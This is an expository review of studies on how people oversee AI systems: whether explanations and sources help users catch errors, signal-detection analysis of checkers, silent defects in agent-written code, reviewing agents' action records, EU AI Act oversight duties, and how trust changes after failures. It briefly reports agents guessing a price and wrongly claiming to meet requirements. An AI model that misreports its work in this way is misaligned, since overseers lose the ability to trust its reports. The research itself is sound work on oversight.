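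In at least one experiment, explanations of what an AI system looked at helped people predict its failures. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) asked 90 people to predict whether a system would answer questions about photographs correctly. Some saw which regions or objects the system had focused on, or a short text about them. These people predicted more accurately than those who saw no explanations, but the improvement was statistically significant only for questions the system got wrong.

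This task was easier than the clinicians' in two ways. Participants needed no expertise to spot a mistake, since anyone can see that a system asked about a man's hat should not be focusing on his shoes. They also made their predictions before they saw the system's answer, so its answer could not sway them. The study had more than 10,000 trials, but the evidence is weaker than that number suggests because each kind of explanation had only 15 participants, and trials by the same person are not independent. *The Illusion of Competence*, which also used questions about pictures, found that explanations did not help people notice the system's limits.

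### Explanations and sources from chatbots

Language models explain most of their answers without being asked. These explanations may not describe how the model reached its answer, but a reader can in principle check the facts in them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied whether such explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

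The researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictitious model called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The table gives the share of Theta's answers that participants accepted.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
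|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the top row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more of both. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so unlike explanations, they helped people tell the two apart.

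The best presentation depends on how often the model is right. When Theta was right half the time, people scored 52.6% with sources alone, 51.5% with both sources and explanations, and 47.7% with explanations alone. If they accepted answers at the same rates from a model that was right 90% of the time, they would score 74% with both, 72% with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone. People might behave differently with a model they knew to be that accurate.

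Sources helped, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Some participants said that the links alone made an answer more credible, which could lead people to believe a wrong answer. Others wrote that they had rejected an answer because the linked pages contradicted it. The pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the result may not hold for a chatbot that cites poor or invented sources.

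Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. For example, Theta wrongly answered "yes" to a question about South America, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million, roughly half the continent's total of about 430 million. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

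Explanations also discouraged further questions. When a wrong answer came with nothing else, participants said they were likely to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time. With an explanation, this fell to 28%.

Other parts of a conversation can reduce checking in the same way. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 180 people who used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. These people were more satisfied, spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They were especially likely to miss a broken requirement if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. Their general trust in the assistant did not change.

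Sources that people have to open may not be enough to help them catch errors. In a pilot for that study, only one of 21 participants spotted a factual error that contradicted a source they could consult, while six noticed a recommendation that broke one of their requirements.

### Explaining uncertainty

A chatbot could also explain why its answer might be wrong. *Show me the evidence* compared such explanations with ordinary ones. In the experiment, 208 people assessed eight factual claims with an AI's help. They all saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two evidence documents. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read which parts of the evidence made the AI more or less certain, and a third got no explanation. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

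The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. People who read about the AI's uncertainty used 71% of right verdicts and 32% of wrong ones. The figures were 76% and 39% with explanations of the verdict, and 73% and 36% with no explanation. Failing to use a right verdict did less harm than in Kim and colleagues' study, because doing more research takes time but does not commit anyone to a wrong answer.

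Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory. One explanation concerned the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build, which the AI judged false with 31% certainty. The explanation listed a phrase that contradicted the claim, then two fragments that lowered the AI's certainty because they matched the claim's wording. A reader could learn from this that the AI was unsure, but the 31% already showed that.

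The evidence documents seem to have mattered more. Almost everyone opened at least one, and 64% opened both for every claim. In earlier studies with links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked them. Placing the evidence beside the answer probably made checking easy enough to be worthwhile, as the cost-benefit theory predicts. But every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them.

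People partly used explanations as a substitute for the evidence. Of those given no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who read an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who read one about the uncertainty. Opening fewer documents did no measurable harm, perhaps because the explanations quoted the evidence. An explanation that misquoted it might have done more harm. Participants also judged the documents by weak cues. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some people took statistics as a sign that a source was reliable.

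### Arguments without a recommendation

Miller, who surveyed the social science of explanation, has proposed that AI systems give evidence for and against each option, without recommending one, and leave the person to decide. He calls this *evaluative AI*. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on an imitation social network.

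Participants had to choose the legal provision that each post violated. A third had no AI help, a third saw one recommended provision with a short justification, and the rest used an "evaluative" version, which let them read arguments for and against several provisions without marking any as the answer. Each participant with AI help reported one post on which the AI was right and one on which it was wrong. When the evaluative version was wrong, it gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision, so it could still mislead people.

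When the AI was wrong about a post, 74% of people with the evaluative version chose the right provision, compared with 46% of those with a recommendation. When the AI was right, 82% and 87% did, a difference that could be due to chance. People with the evaluative version took a median of 236 seconds, compared with 204 for those with a recommendation. If these figures hold, the evaluative version leads to more right choices overall unless the AI is right more than about 86% of the time.

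The benefit was largest for near misses, such as confusing incitement to crime with hate speech. These errors also misled people most when the AI recommended a single provision. The benefit was smaller when the wrong provision had nothing to do with the post, because people often rejected that recommendation anyway. The benefit for related but overly broad provisions did not reliably differ from the benefit for near misses.

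People chose better provisions with the evaluative version, but their reports were no better in other respects. The reasons they wrote did not improve. When the AI's error was an overly broad provision, 92% of people with the evaluative version asked for a severe measure such as removal, compared with 82% of those with a recommendation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The experiment removed the recommendation and added arguments about the alternatives at the same time. Other evidence suggests that showing alternatives is not enough by itself. The two-coloured highlights on the beer reviews, which appeared alongside the AI's recommended answer, did not improve overall accuracy.

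Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found that a ranked list of alternatives can be associated with more over-reliance. They asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases, some with help from GPT-4, which was several years old by then. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a reason for each, and a third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. When the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists with the list gave the same diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Those with a single diagnosis did so 25% to 31% of the time.

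Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12 percentage points above those with no AI and 7 points above those with a single diagnosis. But they followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, about as often as those with a single diagnosis. The model also diagnosed 80% of cases correctly when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 75% when it didn't. Spitzer and colleagues' figures therefore give little support to their conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

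Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The advantage was no longer statistically significant when they kept only cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format. If the reasoning itself helped, it probably did so by making radiologists more likely to accept correct diagnoses.

### Counting across studies

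Fok and Weld collected 29 tasks from studies of explained AI advice and recorded whether people with explanations did better than both the AI alone and people alone. People with explanations did so on eight tasks, but on three of those, people given only the AI's recommendation and confidence did too. Explanations may have made the difference on the other five: solving mazes, answering trivia questions, answering questions from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions on which people could interact with the AI. Fok and Weld judged these to be the only five tasks where the explanation let people verify the answer.

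The match is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree, so choosing between a tick and a cross takes judgment. The tally does not weight studies by size or estimate the average effect of an explanation, so a small study that missed a real benefit counts the same as a large one that found none.

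Beating both the AI and the person is also a demanding standard. On the fake hotel reviews, an explanation could have helped people reject some of the AI's mistakes and still left them far below its 87%. The 21 failures show that explanations rarely helped a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two, but they may still have improved some people's judgment.

The quality of the underlying studies is also a problem, at least in medicine. The 2026 review of medical imaging rated only eight of its studies (16%) as having a low risk of bias. In the most rigorous of these, 118 people compared three types of explanation. The best type improved their understanding, trust and satisfaction, but they were not medical experts.

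## When do people notice that an AI system has failed?

In most of the experiments on explanation, people had to decide what to do with every piece of advice. Someone who oversees a mostly reliable system has a harder job, because usually nothing prompts them to doubt a particular output. The difficulty depends largely on the kind of error. A *visible failure* comes with a signal, such as an error message or a failed test. A *silent failure* is an error that nothing in the system or its surroundings flags to the user. The Royal Majesty's receiver signaled its fault, but none of the officers noticed, so for them the failure was practically silent.

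### Why reliable machines are hard to monitor

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how a person whose routine work is taken over by a machine becomes its supervisor, and so gets less of the experience they need to step in when it fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research that followed. Reliable automation leads people to monitor it less, which researchers call *complacency*. People also tend to defer to a system's recommendation instead of looking for information themselves, which is called *automation bias*.

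The officers on the Royal Majesty seem to have shown both complacency and automation bias. They did not check the GPS against anything else, which looks like complacency. The second officer also reported a buoy he had not seen, which looks more like automation bias.

Checking less can be a reasonable choice. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. One of them said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some chose to check less, while others realised only afterwards that they had, including one who started verifying answers after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

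### Hits and false alarms

Psychologists analyse this kind of task with *signal detection theory*, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to people who check AI output for inaccuracy and unfairness. A check can end in four ways:

| | The checker objects | The checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is wrong** | Hit | Miss |
| **The output is right** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

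The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong outputs the checker objects to, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of right outputs they object to. In the standard model, every output arouses some suspicion, and the checker objects whenever that suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the amounts for right and wrong outputs follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

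Two numbers then describe the checker. *Sensitivity*, *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It equals *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and equals −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. A positive criterion means the checker is reluctant to object.

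In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 39% of the silent defects in an AI agent's code. Assume, for illustration, that they would also have objected to 10% of correct code. Since *z*(39%) is about −0.28 and *z*(10%) about −1.28, their sensitivity would be 1.0 and their criterion 0.8, meaning that they would be weak at telling defective code from correct code and would seldom object. Given one right output and one wrong one, someone with this sensitivity would find the wrong one more suspicious about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

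Telling someone with a sensitivity of about 1 to be more suspicious changes only their criterion (how readily they object), not their sensitivity (how well they tell wrong outputs from right ones). To catch 80% of errors, they would have to object to 44% of right outputs. To catch 80% while objecting to only 10% of right outputs, they would need a sensitivity of 2.1, which requires better evidence or more skill. The debugging exercise tested by He and colleagues made people more sceptical but no better at telling good advice from bad, so it seems to have changed their criterion but not their sensitivity.

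A checker who seldom objects may still be doing the best they can. The best criterion is ln(*r*) / *d*′, where *r* is the number of right outputs for each wrong one, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm and divided by the harm of a miss. If one output in 20 is wrong and both mistakes are equally harmful, the best criterion for this checker is 2.9, and they would catch fewer than 1% of errors. A criterion of 0.8 makes sense only if a miss is about nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

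Rare errors also make checking unrewarding. Suppose each check takes five minutes and the checker has the hit and false-alarm rates above. If one output in 20 is wrong, they will find one error for every 51 checks, which will take more than four hours and produce about five false alarms. If one in 100 is wrong, finding an error will take about 21 hours. Nearly every check will seem pointless, and this impression will grow stronger as the system improves.

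### Silent defects in an agent's code

Dissanayake and colleagues gave six programming tasks each to 36 people who knew some Python. In every task, a coding agent wrote one function. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on examples or question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic tests before they could move on. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functionality.

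The researchers controlled whether the agent's code was correct. Each participant got two correct functions, two with silent defects and two with visible failures. Functions with silent defects passed the tests but broke a less obvious requirement. Functions with visible failures did not pass the tests and came with a comment explaining the problem. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had performed, and then did three more.

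Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.3 compared with 4.1 in the first round, and 4.2 compared with 3.9 in the second).

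Few of these failures came from not checking at all. The table shows how many participants reached each step.

| Step | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

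Participants fixed one more defect in each round without a targeted check.

The largest loss came at the second step, because many people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its code. One task was to add up a member's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this. But anyone who entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have seen a balance of $50 instead of zero.

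In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise what it meant. Knowing Python seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Frequent use of agents may teach people to delegate work but not to find errors in it.

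Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. The longer time includes fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped the others. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.9 points more thorough, on the same five-point scale, for the one they fixed. But they gave these ratings after the task, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

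Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They checked about as often in both rounds but checked better in the second. Seeing their first-round results probably helped, though they had also had more practice. One participant said those results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". People at work rarely get such a clear warning that their recent code may contain hidden errors.

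A visible failure seems to have made participants check more carefully, but only briefly. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and one more fix would have doubled it. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, with between 8% and 75% of participants fixing the defect, but the gap between the two rates remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

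Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round, 50% of those directly after a failure, and 9% of those after a correct task. The drop to 9% is much larger than the rise to 50%. If the drop is real, one success was enough to make people careless again.

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements and heart activity but found no reliable sign that software could use to tell when someone had stopped paying attention. However, participants who fixed a defect spent more of their time not typing than those who didn't (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

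Other clues may come from how people handle text. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 77 people using a chatbot set up to give plausible but false information. When planning a trip, people who relied on it too much typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute without editing. Those who relied on it less did so one to three times a minute, sometimes revised the text, and tended to read the task carefully at the start. These patterns were drawn from 154 clusters of behaviour and need testing on new tasks before anyone uses them to detect overreliance.

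### Reviewing what an agent did

Many agents keep a record of their steps so that users can find mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people can use these records in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

The first study used the agent's ordinary record, a long list of actions with summaries and screenshots. In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's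 official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text version linked its statements to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each design came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

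People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But a reasonable plan is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the same plan can lead to a right or wrong answer. For the aquarium, the obvious plan is to look up the prices, multiply the daily ones by four visits and subtract the cost of the passes. That plan looks just as sensible if the agent guessed the youth price instead of finding it. A flowchart shows the plan clearly, but people can easily miss the guess. In signal detection terms, seeing the plan hardly affects sensitivity, which is people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it can make them more willing to accept every answer.

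Some participants found errors by looking at the agent's process and noticing that a necessary step was missing, such as reading a review to see whether its writer had a child. Participants struggled when a summary included too little about how the agent had reached its answer.

The third study therefore linked the specification to the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

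Participants caught errors faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average compared with 271 with the old one, but they do not appear to have caught more of them. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Their overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of two judgments out of 48, because they rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one.

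The new display made people more confident in their judgments when they missed errors. Their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old display. The ticks may have contributed, because the display showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. The researchers filled in the display by hand, but they followed the agent's own account.

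With only 12 participants, all these estimates are uncertain. The confidence interval for the time saved on correctly identified errors includes zero, and the one for confidence in missed errors only just excludes it. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the displays. Still, they had experience with agents and only had to judge the answers, yet they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. With the old display, their sensitivity was about 1.5 and their criterion about 0.6, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the programmers in the worked example, but were also reluctant to call an answer wrong.

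### Failures in ordinary conversations

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, in which users weren't expecting a researcher to have planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than those in the conversations, labelled 63% of the conversations as involving some kind of failure. In 79% of these, the user gave no sign of a problem. In 12% the user visibly reacted, and in the remaining 9% the user reacted to some problems but not others.

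Potts and Sudhof call a failure "invisible" if the user showed no reaction in the conversation, whether or not they noticed it. Someone who sees that an answer is useless and closes the window counts the same as someone who believes it, so the figures don't show that users miss four failures in five. The most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without getting what they wanted. The type closest to the programming study's silent failures is the "confidence trap", in which the AI states something false with confidence and the user accepts it.

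Conversation length also matters. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no later chance to complain. In conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share was 50%.

Newer models fail less often. Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four models from 2025 and 2026, and the failure rate fell from 42% to under 10% for the newer ones. They report that the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but almost none could have been visible because no user saw these new answers.

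In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) avoid part of this problem by studying only answers that users replied to. They took 368,644 replies to checkable claims or recommendations from two collections of real conversations. An AI classifier labelled each reply, counting "Are you sure?" as checking and "The notice says Monday" as challenging. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers and went ahead without visible scrutiny after the rest.

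Conversations varied widely around that average. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than writing help (5%). Users often see a technical answer fail when they try it, but they get no error message from a weak paragraph.

Users also had little to check the answers against. Only 1.33% of the answers contained a written-out web address, while 31.9% contained wording that appealed to an authority, such as "research" or "experts". The software that detected this wording was correct for only two-thirds of the examples a person reviewed, so the true share is uncertain, though probably still far larger than the share with links. The records may also have lost some links that users saw. This matters because in Kim and colleagues'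 experiment, links to sources helped people reject wrong answers, while explanations without links did not.

Researchers cannot use logs like these to calculate how often people notice wrong answers. Biswas and Lin did not know which answers were right, so their 28.7% combines sensible challenges to wrong answers with needless challenges to right ones. The logs also don't record whether someone clicked on a source, looked the answer up elsewhere or asked a colleague, so a user who did any of these and then carried on would count as accepting the answer. Both studies use conversations that people agreed to release or chose to share publicly, and these people may not be typical.

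### What EU law asks of human overseers

Many laws and policies rely on people to catch AI errors. The EU's AI Act imposes this duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. Providers must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

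- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it safely with a stop button or something similar

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that EU safety rules already cover.

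Developers can easily provide a way to override or stop a system, but an overseer has no reason to use it until they suspect a problem. Knowing about automation bias is not enough to make an overseer suspicious in the right cases. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants knew that the tests covered only the basics, and most still missed silent defects. One interviewee knew they were not evaluating the AI's work and described this as a problem of discipline rather than awareness.

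The duty to understand and monitor the system is the hardest to meet. People can learn where a system fails if its errors follow a simple rule, as Marvin's did, but language models' errors rarely do. In the two 2026 experiments with agents, people caught between 39% and 54% of unflagged errors, even though some were skilled and all had time to check. Neither study tested trained overseers who had worked with one system for months. Such overseers might do better because of their skill, or worse because they would see far fewer errors.

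Article 14 generally requires at least two people to separately verify and confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Suppose each person catches 39% of wrong matches and rejects 10% of right ones. If their mistakes are independent, at least one will object to 63% of wrong matches and 19% of right ones. If they look at the same misleading image and make the same mistake, the second person will add much less.

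*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that training overseers and showing them confidence scores have had inconsistent benefits in earlier research. A more promising method is to have the system propose a small set of answers that very probably includes the right one. On some tasks, people make more accurate decisions when they have to choose from that set.

It is also unclear how good oversight must be to count as effective. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), takes "effective" to mean that human involvement has a real, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are still no clear standards for when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system well enough. An organisation could plant known errors among a system's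 outputs, as in the coding study, and measure how many its overseers catch and how many correct outputs they reject. It could not get either figure from a signed record that someone reviewed each output.

On current evidence, people who review outputs one at a time will probably miss many silent failures. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They recommend that developers and safety officers also monitor the system's performance over many cases.

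Suppose a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans begins to miss 5% of bleeds instead of 2%. For a radiologist who sees ten patients with bleeds a week, the tool would go from missing about one bleed every five weeks to one every two weeks. The radiologist might not notice the change even if they caught every miss. A safety officer who compared the tool's results with the final diagnoses of 1,000 patients with bleeds would expect to find about 50 misses instead of 20.

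## What happens to trust after people see a failure?

Noticing a failure is only useful if the person then adjusts their trust sensibly. They may still trust the system too much and be unprepared for the next failure, or lose so much trust that they give up a system that would have helped them.

Trust typically rises while a system works, drops when people see an error, and then partly recovers. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) recorded this pattern with a robot that helped with construction tasks. People who had only read a short document about the robot gave it an average trust rating of 65.3. The rating rose to 76.5 after the robot delivered some materials and showed a happy face, then fell to 57.0 when it failed. After it apologised and showed a sad face, the rating rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In an information-gathering task,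 the rating fell from 74.2 to 54.1, then rose to 61.0, recovering 34% of the loss.

Failures also tend to affect trust more than successes do. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a system using an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The aid's failures changed people's trust and complacency more than its correct recommendations did. This can be reasonable, because one failure may be much more informative than one success.

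### How far should one error lower trust?

Suppose a person starts with no idea how accurate a system is, so every accuracy from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. Suppose also that each answer has the same chance of being right. After *s* right answers and *f* wrong ones, the person's best estimate of the chance that the next answer will be right is (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

| Record so far | Estimate before the error | Estimate after one error | Right answers needed to return to the earlier estimate |
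|---|---|---|---|
| 10 right answers | 91.7% | 84.6% | 11 |
| 100 right answers | 99.0% | 98.1% | 101 |

After 10 right answers, an error should lower the estimated accuracy by about 7 percentage points, while another right answer would have raised it by only 0.6 points. After 100 right answers, an error should lower it by about 1 point. The estimated error rate nearly doubles in both cases, from 8.3% to 15.4% and from 1.0% to 1.9%. So someone who says after a single error that the system seems twice as likely to fail is about right, but thinking it is no better than a coin flip after 100 right answers and one error is an overreaction.

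Whether the person should also use the system differently depends on the stakes. In Marvin's game, accepting a label was worthwhile if it was more than 80% likely to be right, so one error after either 10 or 100 right answers would not be a reason to stop accepting labels. If a task required 90%, one error would be a good reason to stop after 10 right answers but not after 100.

A much larger drop makes sense when an error could mean that the system has changed. Suppose a system is normally right 99% of the time, but there is a 1% chance that it has just developed a fault that makes half its answers wrong. The chance that its next answer will be right is 98.5%. If that answer is wrong, the chance of a fault rises to 34%, and the chance that the following answer will be right falls to 83%. Five right answers in a row would then bring it back to about 98%, so a sharp drop in trust and a quick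 recovery are both reasonable. If an officer on the Royal Majesty had found the GPS position to be 17 miles off, the officer should have trusted it much less, despite its three and a half years of good service.

Some evidence suggests that people weigh results by how informative they are. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned how far to believe an AI that stated its confidence. The researchers fitted a model with a learning rate, which sets how much each result changes a person's baseline trust. The rate was higher after errors than after right answers when the AI was overconfident (0.46 versus 0.29), but lower after errors when it was underconfident (0.14 versus 0.51). People learned more from results that contradicted the AI's stated confidence, whether those results were errors or right answers.

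People can perceive a decline in an AI system's accuracy when there is none. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people review a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in pictures. Everyone thought the system was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed. Those who corrected the boxes themselves trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked whether the boxes were right, perhaps because correcting an error by hand makes it more memorable.

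But when participants adjusted a list of the words most relevant to a text's topic, a task with no single right answer, making corrections did not lower their trust. They thought the system was improving, which was also wrong.

### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence of overreaction. In one of its five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers and used real students' application data to predict how each student had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted these rankings. Participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, which paid $1 for each of ten forecasts within 5 percentiles of the student's actual rank.

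Before choosing, some participants saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, some made 15 forecasts and saw their own results, some did both, and some did neither. In the paid round, the model missed by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants, and would have earned them $1.78 instead of $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not.

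This was true even of people who had seen the model outperform them. They made up 83% of the participants who saw both sets of results across the five studies, and they were among the least likely to choose the model. Wounded pride can't be the whole explanation, since the effect also appeared when people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts. It appeared again when people ranked US states by airline passengers, where the model made about half as much error as they did. In the smaller of the two airline studies, however, the effect was not significant among those who had seen the model do better.

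Confidence ratings help separate the reasonable part of this reaction from the unreasonable part. In the admissions study, people who had seen no results rated their confidence at 3.04 out of 5 in the model and 2.70 in themselves. Among those who had seen both sets of results, the ratings were 2.63 and 2.66. Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable, because the researchers had described it as sophisticated and it then missed by 23 percentiles on average in the practice round. But the participants had missed by 27, and their confidence in themselves hardly changed. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human. The right choice depended only on which forecaster was better, and a model can fall short of people's expectations and still be the better forecaster.

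People do not seem to avoid algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. They note that influential evidence of aversion comes from people who had seen an algorithm err. Prahl and Van Swol found a similar result in an experiment described in Process Online's *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor*. People trusted human and automated advisers about equally until an adviser gave bad advice, and then they lost more trust in the automated one.

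A common explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so any error shocks them. Researchers call this expectation the *perfect automation schema*. But Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that more recent research has contradicted it.

### Do errors on easy tasks cost more trust?

Errors on easy tasks may be especially damaging to trust, because they suggest that the system can't be trusted with hard tasks either. In two target-detection experiments, when an automated aid made errors on targets that people found easy, they trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult targets. They then performed worse overall than people whose aid had failed only on difficult targets. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants also drew strong conclusions from failures on easy problems. Such conclusions are often wrong for AI systems with uneven abilities.

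*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these errors make people less willing to use a generative AI tool. The researchers showed 577 US adults the tool's attempts at ten diagrams, which ranged from three items in a row to seven items with a fork or something similar. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, and the researchers placed the errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants guessed whether each attempt would succeed, and afterwards saw a summary of the tool's record.

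Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. For each diagram, the software drew a random price. If a participant's bid was at least that high, they paid the random price rather than their bid and used the tool. Otherwise, they paid nothing and did not use it.

The method, known as Becker–DeGroot–Marschak, gives people a reason to bid exactly what they think a try is worth. Suppose a woman thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success, which makes a try worth 30 cents to her. If she bids 20 cents and the price is 25, she misses a good deal. If she bids 40 cents and the price is 35, she pays 5 cents too much. She avoids both mistakes by bidding 30.

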